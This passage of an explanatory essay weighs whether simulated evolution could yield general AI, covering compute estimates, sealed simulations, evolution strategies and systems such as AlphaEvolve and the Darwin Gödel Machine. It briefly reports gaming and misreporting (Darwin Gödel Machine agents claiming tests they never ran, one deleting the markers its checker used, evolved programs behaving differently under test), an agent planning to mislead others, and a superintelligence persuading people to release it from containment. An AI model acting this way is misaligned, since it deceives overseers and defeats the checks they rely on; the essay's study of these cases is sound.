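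A simulated world would have regular patterns too, because a program generates it. An agent that had evolved to look for simple explanations could use that habit in our world. But the coin example shows how a simulation could fail to produce such an agent. If every coin in the simulated world had a 73% chance of heads, an agent born with the fixed rule would be right from the first flip. An agent that used Laplace's rule would lose points while it learned, so selection would favour the fixed rule. A designer who wants agents that can learn about our world has to make the simulated world vary, so that inherited knowledge is often wrong and learning gains an agent more points than it loses.

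### Human mathematics

People are good evidence that an evolved ability can be useful far from where it evolved. They have walked on the Moon, although their ancestors all evolved on Earth. Mathematics is an even better example. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, writing is about 5,000 years old, and calculus dates from the seventeenth century. Natural selection can't have favored our ancestors for doing calculus, yet children from any society can learn it.

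Humans inherit only a rough sense of quantity. Infants and many animals can tell roughly which of two groups is larger. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people whose language has number words only up to about five, can compare large quantities approximately, but in a 2004 study they had trouble with exact subtraction beyond the numbers they could name. Exact arithmetic seems to require a counting system, which is a cultural invention.

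Chollet would therefore count mathematics as evidence for his view. He argued that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language later. He admitted that the evidence is scarce, and such children have usually suffered neglect, which could also explain their difficulties. Yudkowsky adds that this dependence on other people may be an accident of our history. Human children have nearly always grown up around others, so natural selection did not favor minds that could develop alone.

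He also points out that human civilisation had no outside teacher. People developed mathematics themselves, and a simulated population might do the same if it had enough time. His example of learning without teachers is AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for three days, without studying any human games, and became far better than any person. Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules fully describe the game and determine who has won. Mathematics has a similar advantage, since a computer can check a formal proof, but no rule determines which theorems are worth proving.

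Simulating the development of a mathematical culture would take computation beyond that needed to evolve the brains. The world's population has averaged very roughly 300 million over the 5,000 years since the invention of writing. At 10^15 FLOP/s for each brain, simulating all those people would take about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, or about 1.5 million years on today's largest data centre. Most of them did no mathematics, and simulating a community of 1,000 mathematicians for the same period would take only 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, or about five years on the data centre. The smaller figure is probably too low, because real mathematicians took many of their problems from trade, astronomy and engineering, and a simulated community would need these too.

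The designer could save a great deal of time by supplying human culture. An agent that could read human textbooks would not need to rediscover their contents, but it would then depend on human data.

Mathematics is also the ability most likely to be useful outside the simulation, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the physics of the world it was written in. Medicine is the least likely to be useful. Kelly argues that thinking alone will not reveal how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments. Simulated agents could experiment only on simulated cells, so they could learn no more about real cells than the programmer had built into the simulation. They would have to learn medicine after leaving it, from human records and new experiments.

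### Capacities that grow and capacities people want

Chalmers distinguishes a capacity G, which keeps growing, from a capacity H, which people care about. He was writing about AI systems that design better AI systems, but the distinction applies equally well to simulated evolution, where G is whatever the fitness function rewards and H might be the ability to do science. Growth in G is valuable only if H grows with it.

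The connection between G and H can be loose. Chalmers requires only that, for any level of H, there is some level of G beyond which every system of the relevant type has at least that much H. H could grow much more slowly than G and still reach any given level eventually. But if H levels off while G keeps rising, further selection will not help.

How much selection for G improves H depends on how strongly the two are correlated. Suppose G and H each follow a bell curve among the agents. The 1% of agents with the highest G will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on G. If the correlation is 0.5, those agents will average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on H. If it is 0.1, they will average less than 0.3 above, so selection for G would raise H only slightly.

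People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares this to physical strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs too, because age, hormones and exercise affect all muscles. On this view, intelligence is a meaningful idea even if no single part of the brain produces it.

But a correlation that comes from shared causes can disappear where those causes are absent. Chalmers warns that abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in artificial systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, as Legg and Hutter did about IQ tests, that a high score need not mean broad abilities. Simulated agents would be more likely to be good at many things if they used one learning network for everything than if they had a separate circuit for each task.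 Selection can also break a correlation that exists at the start, as it did when Ofria's programs evolved to behave differently during a test. The designer therefore has to keep measuring H during the run rather than rely on an early correlation.

Chalmers gives two reasons for optimism. First, the correlation only has to hold for some type of mind that we can build, not for all possible minds. Second, agents that lack H might still create systems that have it. For instance, evolved agents who were poor at chemistry but excellent at programming might write a good chemistry program, though somebody would still need to tell them about chemistry.

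### Why a sealed simulation is useless

Chalmers considered running advanced AI inside a simulated world for safety. Ideally, nothing inside could affect us until we had decided it was harmless. He concluded that a completely sealed simulation is "impossible, or at least pointless", because people have to at least observe the agents to get any use from them, and observing them lets out information that affects our world.

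Keeping information out of the simulation is just as much of a problem, because agents that know nothing about people can't know what people want done. Chalmers advised against communicating with the agents or giving them human texts, since a very intelligent agent could use what it learned about human psychology to persuade people to let it out. Information about people would therefore make the agents more useful but the simulation less secure.

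This conflict is milder for some tasks than for others. A designer could put a mathematical conjecture into the simulated world as a puzzle, reward any agent that solved it, and have a simple program check the proof. Only the conjecture and its proof would pass between the simulation and the outside world. The same approach would not work for a legal dispute, because the agents would need to know an enormous amount about human life.

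Evolved agents might be able to help people but have no inclination to. Chalmers notes that systems selected for their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species. A designer could influence this somewhat by selecting for helpful actions, but only if the simulation contained people, or something like people, to help.

He suggested opening the simulation gradually, by first observing the agents, then allowing limited communication, and only later giving them access to the outside world. This would be safer than opening it all at once. But unless some of the tests during the run involved human tasks, the designer wouldn't find out whether the agents were useful to people until after paying for the whole run.

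### Evidence from robots and game-playing agents

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how well robot controllers evolved in simulation work on real robots, and they call the difference in performance the *reality gap*. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved neural networks to steer a small two-wheeled robot in a simulation, then copied the networks to a real one. They had measured how the real robot's sensors and wheels behaved, and they tried several levels of random noise in the simulation. The real robot behaved almost exactly as the simulated one had when the noise was realistic, but the match was worse when it was not.

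This is encouraging, but the tasks were only to avoid obstacles and move towards a light, and the simulation was accurate because people had measured the real robot. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data.

Evolution can also use details that the designer never noticed. In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real, reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it relied on physical quirks of the chip, and it did worse when Thompson moved it to a different part of the same chip.

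One remedy is to vary the simulation so much that the real world looks like another variation. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while varying properties such as friction and the size of the cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand solved about 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the most scrambled ones, after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The variation took a lot of extra computation. In an earlier project with the same hand, learning to turn a block took about 3 years of simulated practice in a fixed simulation and about 100 years in a varied one.

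Other researchers have tested whether agents can transfer general problem-solving skills between games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind project in which agents played games in 3D worlds with ramps, platforms and coloured objects. Each game was built from simple conditions such as "hold the purple sphere" or "be near the opponent". The agents could see their goal but received no signal when they met it. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games and gone through five generations of training, each building on the best agent from the one before.

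The researchers then tested the agent on games it had never played. It met the low bar of scoring at least once in every test game that a person could have solved. In a set of games the researchers wrote by hand, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag, it met its goal for an average of about 585 of the 900 steps in each game.

In one test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation it had never encountered in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then used a device to freeze the slab in place and walked up it. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had been looking for a hidden ramp or whether throwing things was a habit it fell back on when nothing else worked.

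XLand mainly used reinforcement learning, but it also had an evolutionary part. It trained a population of agents in parallel and regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Without this, the best agent did about 20% worse. Choosing training games to suit the agents' current ability mattered more, since performance fell by about 65% without it.

These results are good evidence that agents from a simulation can do more than what they trained for. However, every test used the same physics, controls and small set of objects as the training games, so the agents had much less to adapt to than they would in our world. DeepMind's AdA (2023) could learn unfamiliar games within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, but those games also took place in a version of XLand.

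DeepMind's later agents transferred their skills more widely by starting from human data. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team further trained Gemini, Google's general AI model, mostly on recordings of people playing. In the games it trained on, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and almost as often as human players. It could also carry out some tasks in games it had never seen and in realistic worlds generated by another AI model. It followed instructions in French, German and Chinese, although its game training was all in English.

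The SIMA Team notes that earlier agents that learned everything from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. Agents have improved since then partly by drawing on human knowledge, which a purely evolved population would not have. It also helped that even the unfamiliar games were designed by people for other people, with menus, tools and goals like those in other games.

### Languages that people cannot read

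An evolved population might solve a problem people care about but be unable to explain the solution. Researchers have studied this on a small scale by giving artificial agents a task that requires communication and letting them invent their own signals. In a typical experiment, one agent sees which of two pictures is the target and sends a symbol to another agent, and both receive a reward if the second agent chooses the right picture. These experiments usually train the agents by reinforcement learning, not evolution, but in either case the agents have no reason to make their signals clear to people.

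The agents often communicate successfully in ways that people find hard to interpret. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two agents exchange questions and answers about the colour, shape and style of an object. The agents got nearly perfect scores but, unlike people, they did not settle on a separate word for each property. They did so only after the researchers cut the number of available symbols and removed one agent's memory.

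In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found that agents trained to communicate about photographs could also communicate about images of random noise. The agents' symbols apparently did not stand for things such as dogs or cars, even though the agents successfully used them to pick out pictures of those things. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents that could choose the length of their messages used the longest ones for the most common meanings. Human languages do the opposite, because speaking takes effort. Adding a penalty for long messages made the agents' language more like ours.

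These languages are tiny, and a richer one might be easier to decipher because it would have more structure to study. But people learning an unknown human language can rely on what they share with its speakers, such as hunger, bodies and families, and simulated agents might share none of these with us.

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026), a study by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, start with human language rather than having to evolve it, because an existing language model makes their decisions. Twenty agents begin on a 50-by-50 grid, where they gather food, share or steal energy, reproduce and die after at most 100 time steps. They can send messages and leave written notes, which other agents can find, edit and pass on after the author has died.

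People can read nearly everything the agents write. The notes include food maps, plans for sharing energy, orders to report to a "command hub" and manifestos against those orders. One agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it meant to mislead others and leave the way clear. A different language model could read the records of whole populations and trace which notes inspired later ones. In the main version of the simulation, the longest chains of notes averaged 175 steps.

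When agents could write notes but not read existing ones, the chains were much shorter, groups kept less shared knowledge, and aggression was more common.

None of this shows that an evolved population would produce culture that people could read. The language model's internal settings never change, and mutation alters only the numbers that describe an agent's personality, such as how dominant or agreeable it should be. The agents' language, reasoning and much of their knowledge come from text written by people. The researchers think the agents' general friendliness also comes partly from training, because developers usually train language models to be cooperative. Most of the notes also repeated earlier ones, and only about 0.4% of those in the main version received a medium or high score for novelty.

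Starting with a language model also takes far more computation. The model in *TerraLingua* has 32 billion parameters, so it performs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word). A decision that takes 500 tokens would need about 3 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 700 million times as much as one step takes for a simple agent in the Kempner study. With the same computation, a designer could run far fewer agents, though each would begin with abilities that might otherwise take most of a run to evolve.

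### What a designer would have to include

A designer who wants abilities that people can use has to give up some speed, some independence from human data, or both:

| What to include | What it helps with | Cost in speed | Use of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics that resembles ours | Robotics, engineering and some science | High, because the simulation needs more detail | Measurements of the real world |
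| Worlds that vary in their rules and contents | Learning in unfamiliar settings, including ours | About 30 times as much practice in OpenAI's block-turning experiment | Little, if a program generates the variation |
| Formal mathematics and programming puzzles | Abilities that do not depend on physics | Low, because a computer can check the answers | Only the choice of problems |
| Human language | Giving instructions and understanding the results | High, because agents need larger networks and time to learn | A great deal of text |
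| Human tasks in the fitness function | Keeping G connected to the H that people want | High if each task takes long to perform or score | Examples of the tasks and of good answers |
| People to help, real or simulated | Agents that are willing to be useful | High if real people take part, because they work at human speed | Records of what people want and how they behave |

Not every project needs everything in the table. Varied worlds and formal puzzles might be enough for a project that aims to produce new mathematics, and its population could evolve with almost no human data. A household robot would need realistic physics and some grasp of language. An agent that could do most of the work people do would need nearly everything in the table.

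The designer could reduce the computing required by leaving human language and tasks out of the run and teaching them to the best agents afterwards. Today's largest data centre could simulate thirty years of education for one agent with a humanlike brain in about 17 minutes. Giving a million candidates the same education during the run would take about 32 years. But if agents are taught only after the run, selection never favours those that are good at learning from people, and the best agents may turn out to be unteachable. Educating one candidate in every thousand during the run would take about 12 days of computing and could reveal this problem before the run ended.

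## Comparing simulated evolution with training on human data

Nobody evolved a population to produce today's general AI systems. Their developers started with human text, the resource that a purely evolved population lacks.

### How developers made today's general AI systems

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, a large neural network predicts each token in an enormous quantity of text from the tokens before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then uses gradient descent to adjust every parameter so that the correct token becomes a little more likely. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, its *loss*, the measure of error, is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.69.

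In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text. The next stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant by rewarding it for doing tasks well.

Methods for training on human data are still improving quickly. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to the start of 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A ten-year run of simulated evolution that starts today should therefore be compared with what training on human data will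 be able to do in ten years.

### A gap of fourteen orders of magnitude

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. More recent models did not necessarily use more. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A reply to that post notes that the largest ones could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

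| What the computation produced | FLOP | Time at 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain's activity up to the age of thirty | 10^24 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 hours |
| Most of the Claude models released in 2026, at most | 10^26 | 28 hours |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 6 days |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (the evolution anchor) | 10^41 | 3 trillion years |

Grok 4 therefore used about 200 trillion times less computation than the evolution anchor, a gap of 14.3 orders of magnitude. The Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may infer a model's training computation from its benchmark scores. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that most recent frontier models have no estimate. An error that large would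 still leave a gap of about 13 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The comparison is also slightly biased against evolution, because the anchor includes lineages that did not lead to general intelligence, whereas Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run, not the experiments before it. But even if all the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 had run experiments at full speed for a year, they would have performed only about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 billion times less than the anchor.

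Models trained on human data start with text that people wrote, in languages that many generations had already made learnable. Evolution had to produce the brains, languages and cultures behind that text. This comparison therefore doesn't show that engineers have found a way to do what evolution did with a 200-trillionth of the computation.

The computation that went into writing the training text can be roughly estimated. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. If people wrote all of it at 20 words a minute, with brains that perform 10^15 FLOP/s, the writing took about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, over 60 times as much as Grok 4's training. This estimate excludes everything the writers had to learn first and the evolution that made them able to learn it.

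The gap shows that people who already have human culture can create broadly capable AI with far less than 10^41 FLOP. The anchor has held as an upper bound on what engineers would need, though a very loose one. The outcome also favours what Shulman and Bostrom called the argument from problem difficulty, on which engineers succeed by whatever method works. It provides almost no evidence about how much computation a population would need if it began with no text.

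### Why gradients usually beat mutations

Gradient descent gets far more information from each test of a large network than mutation does, and this advantage doesn't depend on human text.

For example, a single artificial neuron might have three weights, a, b and c, and inputs of 1, 2 and 2. Its output is a + 2b + 2c, and the correct output is 9. All three weights start at zero, so the output is 0 and the loss, the square of the error, is 81.

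The gradient measures how the loss changes as each weight changes. Here it is 2 × (output − 9) × input, or −18 for a, −36 for b and −36 for c. The loss will fall if all three weights rise, and fastest if b and c rise twice as much as a. Mutation changes the weights at random, without using this information, and testing the result gives only the new loss. The table compares steps of the same length, 0.6.

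| Step | a | b | c | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81.0 |
| Along the gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| Mutation 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 67.2 |
| Mutation 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 96.0 |
| Combination of the two mutations | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 61.9 |

Mutation 1 is an improvement, so selection would keep it, although it moved c the wrong way. A single score can't reveal that.

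The last row uses an *evolution strategy*, which moves the parent towards the mutations that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Mutation 1 minus mutation 2 is (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and shrinking this to a length of 0.6 gives the weights in the table. All three weights have moved in the right direction, and the result is better than either mutation, though still worse than following the gradient.

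With three weights the difference is modest. It grows with the size of the network, because a random step in n dimensions typically moves only 1/√n as far along the gradient as a step of the same length taken directly along it. For a billion parameters that is about one part in 32,000, and half of all mutations point the wrong way. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, works backwards from the error through the network and takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forwards. The forward and backward passes together therefore take about as much computation as testing three mutants, and they give a direction for every parameter, regardless of the network's size.

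*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) reports that, in evolution strategies, the variance of the estimated direction of improvement contains a factor of mn + 1 for a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that factor is about 17 million. Averaging over more mutations reduces the variance proportionally, so cancelling the factor would take about 17 million mutations for one of the hundreds of matrices in a large model.

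Gradients exist only where a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the score. A program either runs or crashes, and a network must have a whole number of layers, so searching over programs or network structures requires another method, such as mutation. Mutation also needs only a score, which is all that many real tasks provide.

### Evolution strategies for large language models

Reinforcement learning for language models has some of the same problems as mutation. A model may write a thousand tokens and receive one score for the whole answer, so the training program has to work out which tokens contributed to the score. Evolution strategies now perform about as well as reinforcement learning in this setting.

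Few researchers expected them to. Earlier implementations had used populations of 10,000 or more to train networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every parameter of language models with up to eight billion, using a population of only 30. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model, adding a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
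2. Let each copy answer the test questions and score its answers.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its rescaled score, average the results, and add a fraction of that average to the original model.

The copies always output their most likely next token, so differences in their scores come only from the changes to their parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can use 100, 50, 6 and 3 to make 950, as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of the seven models. The reinforcement learning result is the best of three versions.

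| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning with all seven, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run and kept them the same for every evolutionary run. It was also less prone to exploit the reward. When they rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning tended to find loopholes unless they added a penalty, while models trained with the evolution strategy kept behaving sensibly. They suggest that this is because the evolution strategy rewards a group of similar models together, and a trick that works only at one exact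 setting of the parameters fails when those parameters are randomly changed.

By the reasoning in the previous section, 30 mutations should reveal almost nothing about billions of parameters. The most likely explanation for the success is that pretraining had already given the model much of the arithmetic and language that Countdown needs. A fairly small adjustment may then be enough, and many different changes to the parameters may produce it. A network with random parameters would solve no problems, and neither would its 30 mutants, so selection would have nothing to act on, as happened in Avida when the researchers rewarded only EQU.

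A stricter test is to train a language model by mutation from the start. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes this more practical. Giving every weight in a large matrix its own random change takes a lot of memory and computation. EGGROLL instead generates two thin matrices and multiplies them to get the changes. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This greatly restricts each mutation, but not the average over a large population. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* found that the restriction adds little noise, about 0.1% for a matrix of this size according to its formula.

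In one comparison, EGGROLL, which uses mutation, got a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, better than the 3.58 for backpropagation (lower is better). But capable language models need less than 1 bit per byte, so neither method had produced anything close to one. Mutation has matched gradients for some ways of adjusting a trained model, but not for the pretraining that gives a frontier model most of its abilities.

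### Whether engineers have taken evolution's place

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that evolution is a poor guide to how people would create general intelligence. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), he describes an outer algorithm, such as natural selection or gradient descent, that searches for an inner algorithm, such as a brain or a trained network. He rejects the combination of three claims:

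- People will run an outer algorithm that finds an inner one.
- The outer algorithm will do most of the real design work, and the programmers will not understand the result.
- The inner algorithm will be intelligent by itself, without the outer one running.

Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime learning with an AI's training. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution. Like Moravec, he cites the invention of flying machines, and adds that people also invented every well-known learning algorithm.

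Byrnes argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, because they may need weeks on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles that people can understand. He also thinks that early humans found it hard to start a culture of shared ideas, like language, and that programmers don't face this difficulty.

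If he is right, today's systems are better compared with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by the age of thirty than with 10^41. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the brain's figure, which is far closer to it than to 10^41. The models are still much worse than people at learning from a given amount of text. Someone who has heard and read a billion words by the age of thirty has encountered less than a ten-thousandth as many words as Llama 3 was trained on. Evolution apparently produced a learning method that gets more from each word, and developers have compensated by training models on much more text.

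Events have supported Byrnes's main point, since engineers wrote the learning algorithms behind today's general AI systems. His other claims are less well supported. He doubted that the kind of learning GPT-3 did would be enough for general intelligence, and expected that an AGI would have to keep updating itself as it worked, as a brain does. But today's systems do most of their work with fixed parameters, using the information in their input text. And although people wrote the training code, gradient descent found the methods a trained model uses to reason, so it did a large share of the design work.

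Clune had made nearly the opposite prediction in 2019. He described the usual way of doing AI research as a "manual" approach, in which researchers invent building blocks one at a time and somebody eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. He thought this final step might need something like the Apollo programme. His alternative, the AI-generating algorithm, has three pillars:

- searching automatically for the structure of the network
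- searching automatically for the learning algorithm
- generating the environments in which agents learn

An AI-generating algorithm need not use evolution, but evolution is Clune's main evidence that the idea can work, because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. He also argued from the history of AI. Researchers spent decades writing programs to detect edges and textures in images, but from about 2012 networks that learned everything from examples outperformed those programs. By 2019 an automatic search had also found the best network structure for a leading image-recognition test. Clune expected learned methods to replace hand-designed ones at every level, and thought his approach would probably produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain.

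So far the manual approach is ahead, though it hasn't looked much like his description. Developers trained one general design, the transformer, on far more data, without having to assemble hundreds of separate parts. This fits his view that simple methods able to use a lot of computation tend to win.

Byrnes and Clune disagree mainly about whether searching for learning algorithms would take too much compute. Each candidate has to learn before it can be scored. If every test were a full training run of 10^26 FLOP, a million tests would take 10^32 FLOP, or about 3,000 years on today's largest data centre. A search that uses less compute has to test candidates on small problems, and it works only if the winners also do well on large ones. Small tests can mislead, since brains that failed in the Harvard ecology study's small worlds succeeded in larger ones. The search would take far less compute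 if some method could propose candidates good enough to reduce the number of tests from millions to hundreds.

A few researchers still want to replace gradients. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, blames faults such as flattery and confident false statements on training towards proxies for what people want. Zare proposes that computational units instead mutate blindly and compete for energy, with no reward to exploit. The framework is so far theoretical, and Zare accepts that the energy equation determining which units survive is a designed selection criterion. Units would therefore evolve to exploit whatever that equation favours, and using simulated energy efficiently is no closer to what people want than scoring well on a test.

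### What happened to the biological anchors forecast

Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to predict a search's efficiency. Her 2020 draft put the most likely arrival of transformative AI in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, now considers that date implausible and puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But he thinks she was right about most of the difficult questions, including her central assumption that existing methods would keep improving as developers used more computation.

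The forecast depended on *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Alexander draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's model and a later version of it had projected about 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

Most of the error came from algorithms, whose efficiency about tripled each year, while the forecast had assumed annual gains of 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a harder and less well-defined goal. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be made. She had said that she spent less time on this part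 of the model than on any other. With the corrected growth rates, the later version of the model predicts AGI in 2030.

The evolution anchor contributed little to the forecast's error. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, would hardly have changed the forecast. He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's calculation puts it at 10^41.

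The measured threefold yearly gains in efficiency came from thousands of researchers improving gradient-based training, and nobody has measured a comparable trend for evolving general intelligence. If simulated evolution did improve at the same rate, it would gain the 11.5 orders of magnitude needed for a ten-year run in about 24 years. Cotra's error is a reason to be more uncertain about S, but it doesn't support a particular higher value.

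### When a language model proposes the mutations

Since 2022, researchers have combined evolution with language models by letting the model write the variations. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It works on any problem where a computer can score a program's output:

1. Keep a database of programs and their scores.
2. Pick some of the better or more unusual ones and show them to Google's Gemini models.
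3. Ask the models to write changes to the code.
4. Run the new program, score it, add it to the database if it is good enough, and repeat.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. When DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. At Google, it found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and it sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

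The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues also published in May 2025, applies the same idea to AI agents. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools and instructions for working on software. An agent examines its failures and rewrites its own code, and the system tests the resulting offspring. Working offspring go into an archive, where even a mediocre agent has some chance of becoming a parent.

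After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, which is consistent with the Avida and maze experiments, where keeping candidates that looked like failures helped.

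Some agents also exploited familiar loopholes, such as claiming to have run tests that they had not run. When the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding these false claims, one got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect them.

Two systems from 2026 extended these ideas. Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents lets agents rewrite both how they do tasks and the procedure that produces the next generation. It also works outside programming. On a test of predicting whether reviewers would accept a research paper, its score rose from 0 to about 0.71, partly because the first agent's answers weren't in a usable form. TTT-Discover keeps a store of promising solutions, as AlphaEvolve does, but while working on a problem it also uses reinforcement learning to update the language model that generates the mutations, through gradient descent. On a question from the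 mathematician Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered the best known bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876.

All of these except TTT-Discover leave the language model's parameters unchanged. They count as simulated evolution because they repeatedly copy, vary and select programs. But they are not examples of evolution producing general intelligence, because nearly all the general ability was there before the first generation. Without the language model, the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent would be a set of tools and instructions with nothing to use them. If random changes to the code replaced the model's edits, most offspring would not run.

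Their success does suggest a way to search with less computation. A random mutation takes almost no computation, whereas a model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a proposal of 10,000 tokens. That would not be worthwhile in Avida, where a test takes a fraction of a second. If the test is a long training run, the proposal adds negligible computation, and even a modest increase in the share of good proposals would save many times that amount. So language models could make the search for learning algorithms that Clune wanted, and Byrnes thought would take too much computation, much more feasible.

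AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training is a small step in that direction because it made the next model slightly easier to produce. If such systems discovered much better learning algorithms, selection would have helped produce models with more general intelligence than those the search started with. But the search would still have started with models trained on human text, so we could infer little from its running time about how long evolution would take without them.
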